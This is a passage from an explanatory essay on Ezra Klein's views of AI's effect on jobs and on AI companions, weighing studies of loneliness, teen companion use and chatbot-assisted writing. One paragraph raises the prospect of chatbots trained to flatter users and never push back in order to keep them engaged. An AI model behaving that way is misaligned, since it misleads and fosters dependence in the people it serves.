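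The second argument is the Jevons paradox, named after the economist William Stanley Jevons, who wrote about coal in 1865. James Watt's steam engine got more than twice as much power from each ton, but Britain's demand for coal tripled because people found new uses for it. Eldar Maksymov, an accounting professor, sees the same pattern in his field, where the number of accountants quadrupled in the 40 years after the first electronic spreadsheet.

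In 2023, Klein doubted that AI would be reliable or focused enough to raise productivity much. By 2026, he accepted that AI "often outperforms real people on real tasks" but still expected plenty of work for people. In the AMA episode, he said people might turn to friendship and time in the park once they cared less about paid work, whereas in the column he described human connection becoming the paid work. He was still suspicious of busyness, writing that people with small armies of agents felt more productive but that he hadn't noticed their work improving.

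The Jevons argument only works within limits. If AI halves the labor in an audit, companies must buy more than twice as many audits before accountants gain any jobs. Spreadsheets still needed accountants to run them, but if an agent can do the whole audit, extra demand means more agents, and accountants have to rely on clients who want a human. Klein's use of the overall unemployment rate is weaker still, because he had just explained to Clark how graduates could suffer badly without that rate changing much.

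Research from later in 2026 supports his doubt about a general collapse in employment and, less firmly, his worry about young workers. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...* (August 2026), by Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen of Stanford, found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. But Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially cut hiring, according to Head Topics' *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (November 2026). Hiring of young people had also fallen in jobs with little exposure to AI, which suggests that something else explains at least part of the decline.

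Productivity is harder to judge. In July, the economist Jed Kolko told EconoFact (2026) that AI showed up clearly in figures for capital spending, trade and share prices, but these mostly measure investment in AI rather than what people get out of it. The economist Carl Benedikt Frey, in *AI Productivity Growth Won’t Match the Computer Revolution*, expects courts, insurers and professional standards to hold back the gains because they change more slowly than the models. Anthropic had a small version of this problem. Clark told Klein that once Claude was producing far more code, checking and merging it became a bottleneck, and the company had to rebuild that process before it could use the extra output.

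## AI companions and Klein's own use of chatbots

In April 2023, Klein hoped that AI might one day leave people more time for their friends. But people could spend that time with chatbots instead, and listeners raised this possibility in both AMA episodes that advertised AI as a topic.

### From loneliness to friendship

The April episode covered whether AI companions could help with widespread loneliness. In December, The Ezra Klein Show (2023) addressed whether AI "can really replace human friendships". Both episode descriptions list the questions without Klein's answers, so they don't show whether he changed his mind.

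The two questions differ enough that he could have said yes to the first and no to the second. Loneliness is a feeling, and a pet or a radio can ease it. A friend also has a life of their own, asks for help as well as giving it, and sometimes says things the other person doesn't want to hear. Companies can train a chatbot to disagree, but they may have little reason to if users prefer flattery. In the Ryan Institute on Complexity's *Our Chatbot Friends and Lovers (with Pat Pataranutaporn)* (2026), Pataranutaporn, a researcher at the MIT Media Lab, says chatbots that never push back are dangerous. He wants people to judge AI by how well it improves their lives rather than how long it keeps them engaged.

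Klein's clearest statement about AI companions comes from outside the AMA episodes, in an early 2026 interview with James Talarico, a Democratic state legislator in Texas. Gigafact's *We do not know what it will mean*, an extract from an unedited transcript, attributes the remarks to Klein. He asked what would happen if companies created AI friends and family that were very good at producing what each person wants to see. He said nobody knows how such relationships will change people, "to say nothing of changing children", and that this part of AI "maybe scares me the most".

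That is very different from the hopeful questions of April 2023, when listeners asked how AI might make their children's lives better. It also fits what Klein told The Last Invention in December 2025, when he wanted lawmakers to start with children's use of companions. He said people mostly discuss how AI changes, but a key question is "how the AI changes us".

Klein discussed a related problem in that month's AMA episode. The episode description advertised a question about how politicians might help young people who feel adrift, and the reading list included "The Goon Squad", Daniel Kolitz's essay about men who build their lives around online pornography. The description doesn't mention AI companions, although they would have been an obvious next topic.

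### The evidence on companions

Social use of chatbots was surging by November 2026, according to *When lonely hearts turn to AI* (Laine Perfas, 2026), a Harvard Gazette article introducing an expert discussion. Research from the previous year gives some support to both the hope that AI companions relieve loneliness and the fear that they worsen it.

The hopeful evidence comes from *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2025), by Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School and colleagues. In one experiment, talking to an AI companion reduced loneliness about as much as talking to another person, and more than watching YouTube videos. In another, people who used a companion every day for a week felt less lonely after their sessions. The researchers found that feeling heard explained much of the benefit. People also underestimated how much the companion would help them.

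*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu, Danry and colleagues, 2025) reports a longer trial by a team that included Pataranutaporn and OpenAI staff. The researchers randomly assigned 981 people to different versions of ChatGPT for four weeks and collected more than 300,000 messages. Some participants typed, some spoke to a neutral voice and others spoke to a more engaging one. The researchers also asked some people to discuss personal subjects and others to discuss impersonal ones, and let the rest choose.

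The voice versions at first seemed better than text at limiting loneliness and emotional dependence, but the advantage shrank among people who used them a lot. Personal conversations slightly increased loneliness compared with open-ended ones but tended to lower dependence. Across all groups, people who used the chatbot more each day were lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable with other people.

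That last result supports Klein's fear less than it seems to. The researchers randomly assigned the type of chatbot but not the amount of use, so lonely people may have chosen to talk to it more. The trial also had no group that went without a chatbot, so it can't show whether ChatGPT left people lonelier than they would otherwise have been. And ChatGPT is a general assistant, whereas a companion app gives its chatbot a personality and encourages users to grow attached to it.

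Together, the two studies suggest that a companion can make a lonely person feel better for a while. They provide much less evidence about whether it can replace a friend, because the harm might take years to appear. Someone who feels better after an evening with a chatbot may have less reason to call anybody, yet that evening would count as a success in a week-long experiment.

Neither study tested what Klein feared most, the effect on children. Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that studies children's use of technology, surveyed 1,060 American teenagers aged 13 to 17 for *Talk, Trust, and Trade-Offs* (2025). It found that 72% had used an AI companion at least once. About a third of users found these conversations at least as satisfying as talking to their real friends, but 80% of users spent more time with their friends. Because the survey was done only once, it can't show how growing up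 with a companion affects someone.

### What AI reveals about being human

Karma and Klein also discussed what AI systems are "unveiling about what it means to be human", in the words of The Ezra Klein Show's description. Two works on the April reading list are closely related to this question and help explain why AI companions are so unsettling.

Meghan O'Gieblyn's *God, Human, Animal, Machine* (2021) begins with an artificial companion, Sony's robot dog Aibo. O'Gieblyn, an essayist who studied at a Bible college and later lost her faith, lived with Aibo and caught herself responding to it as if it were a real dog. The book is about the metaphors people use for minds and machines, and how old religious questions return in discussions of technology.

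She observes that people keep changing their account of what makes them special. For centuries, philosophers put humans above animals because humans could reason. Now that computers beat people at many tests of reasoning, people say that what matters is the ability to feel and perceive, which they share with animals. Companion chatbots make this newer claim harder to defend, because they talk fluently about feelings whether or not they have any.

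In her talk *Resisting Dehumanization in the Age of "AI"*, Emily Bender objects to describing minds as computers because the metaphor treats one kind of mental activity as intelligence and devalues the rest of human experience. She also objects that it treats people as isolated individuals, ignoring their communities and relationships. In the April episode, Klein responded to this kind of criticism mostly by talking about work.

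Bender's point about relationships applies even more directly to AI companions than to work. On her view, describing friendship as an exchange of supportive messages leaves out most of what a friend is, and anyone who accepts that description will see little difference between a friend and a good chatbot. But her argument doesn't show that a companion is useless to someone who has no friends, which was the situation behind the April question about loneliness.

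### What Klein uses chatbots for

None of the AMA episodes from December 2024 to the summer of 2026 advertises a question about Klein's own use of chatbots, and nobody asks one in the December 2024 transcript. His comments on the subject come from other interviews.

In April 2024, Klein admitted that he had hardly found a use for chatbots. His guest on The Ezra Klein Show's *How Should I Be Using A.I. Right Now?* was Ethan Mollick, a Wharton School professor who had spent many hours testing them. In his introduction, Klein said that AI was clearly a "wildly powerful technology" that could transform the economy, but that he had no idea how to make it useful in his own work. Two months earlier, he had casually recommended GPT-4 for making campaign ads, so he seems to have found it easier to imagine AI doing other people's work than his own.

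Mollick advised Klein to think of a chatbot as a relationship rather than a tool. He also told him that the companies had no hidden instruction manual and didn't know everything their systems could do. That made Klein's difficulty less surprising, since every user had to learn by experiment what the models were good for. But the advice is in some tension with Klein's later fear of AI relationships, because the habits that get better work out of a chatbot, such as talking to it at length and treating it as a partner, may also make users more likely to grow attached to it.

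By 2025, Klein was firmer about what he would not hand over to AI. In *Ezra Klein*, an episode of David Perell's podcast How I Write, he explained why he doesn't write with it. In his summary of the conversation, Perell distinguishes talking, where people explore ideas, from writing, where they make them rigorous. Klein made a similar point about first drafts to Jack Clark in 2026. Editing a chatbot's draft may not make up for the lost thinking, because fluent prose can hide a gap in the reasoning that the writer would have found while drafting.

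He was also wary of summaries. According to How I Write, wrongly believing you have read a book is more dangerous than not reading it at all. People who haven't read a book usually know it, and may stay quiet or go and read it. But after reading a summary, they may confidently repeat its conclusions without knowing what evidence supports them or what the summary left out.

These are good reasons for a columnist and interviewer, whose job is largely to think in public. They are less convincing for routine documents, and Klein himself didn't much like the marketing copy he once wrote. His objections also leave him free to have a chatbot help find sources, check a transcript or argue with him before he starts writing. Those arguments would belong to the exploratory stage that he associates with conversation.

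In December 2026, Klein interviewed the novelist Kazuo Ishiguro about *Klara and the Sun* (2021). Its narrator, Klara, is a robot sold as an "Artificial Friend" to a sick teenager named Josie. Josie's mother hopes Klara can imitate Josie well enough to take her place if she dies. Klara comes to believe that she would have failed however well she copied Josie, because what made Josie special was in the people who loved her.
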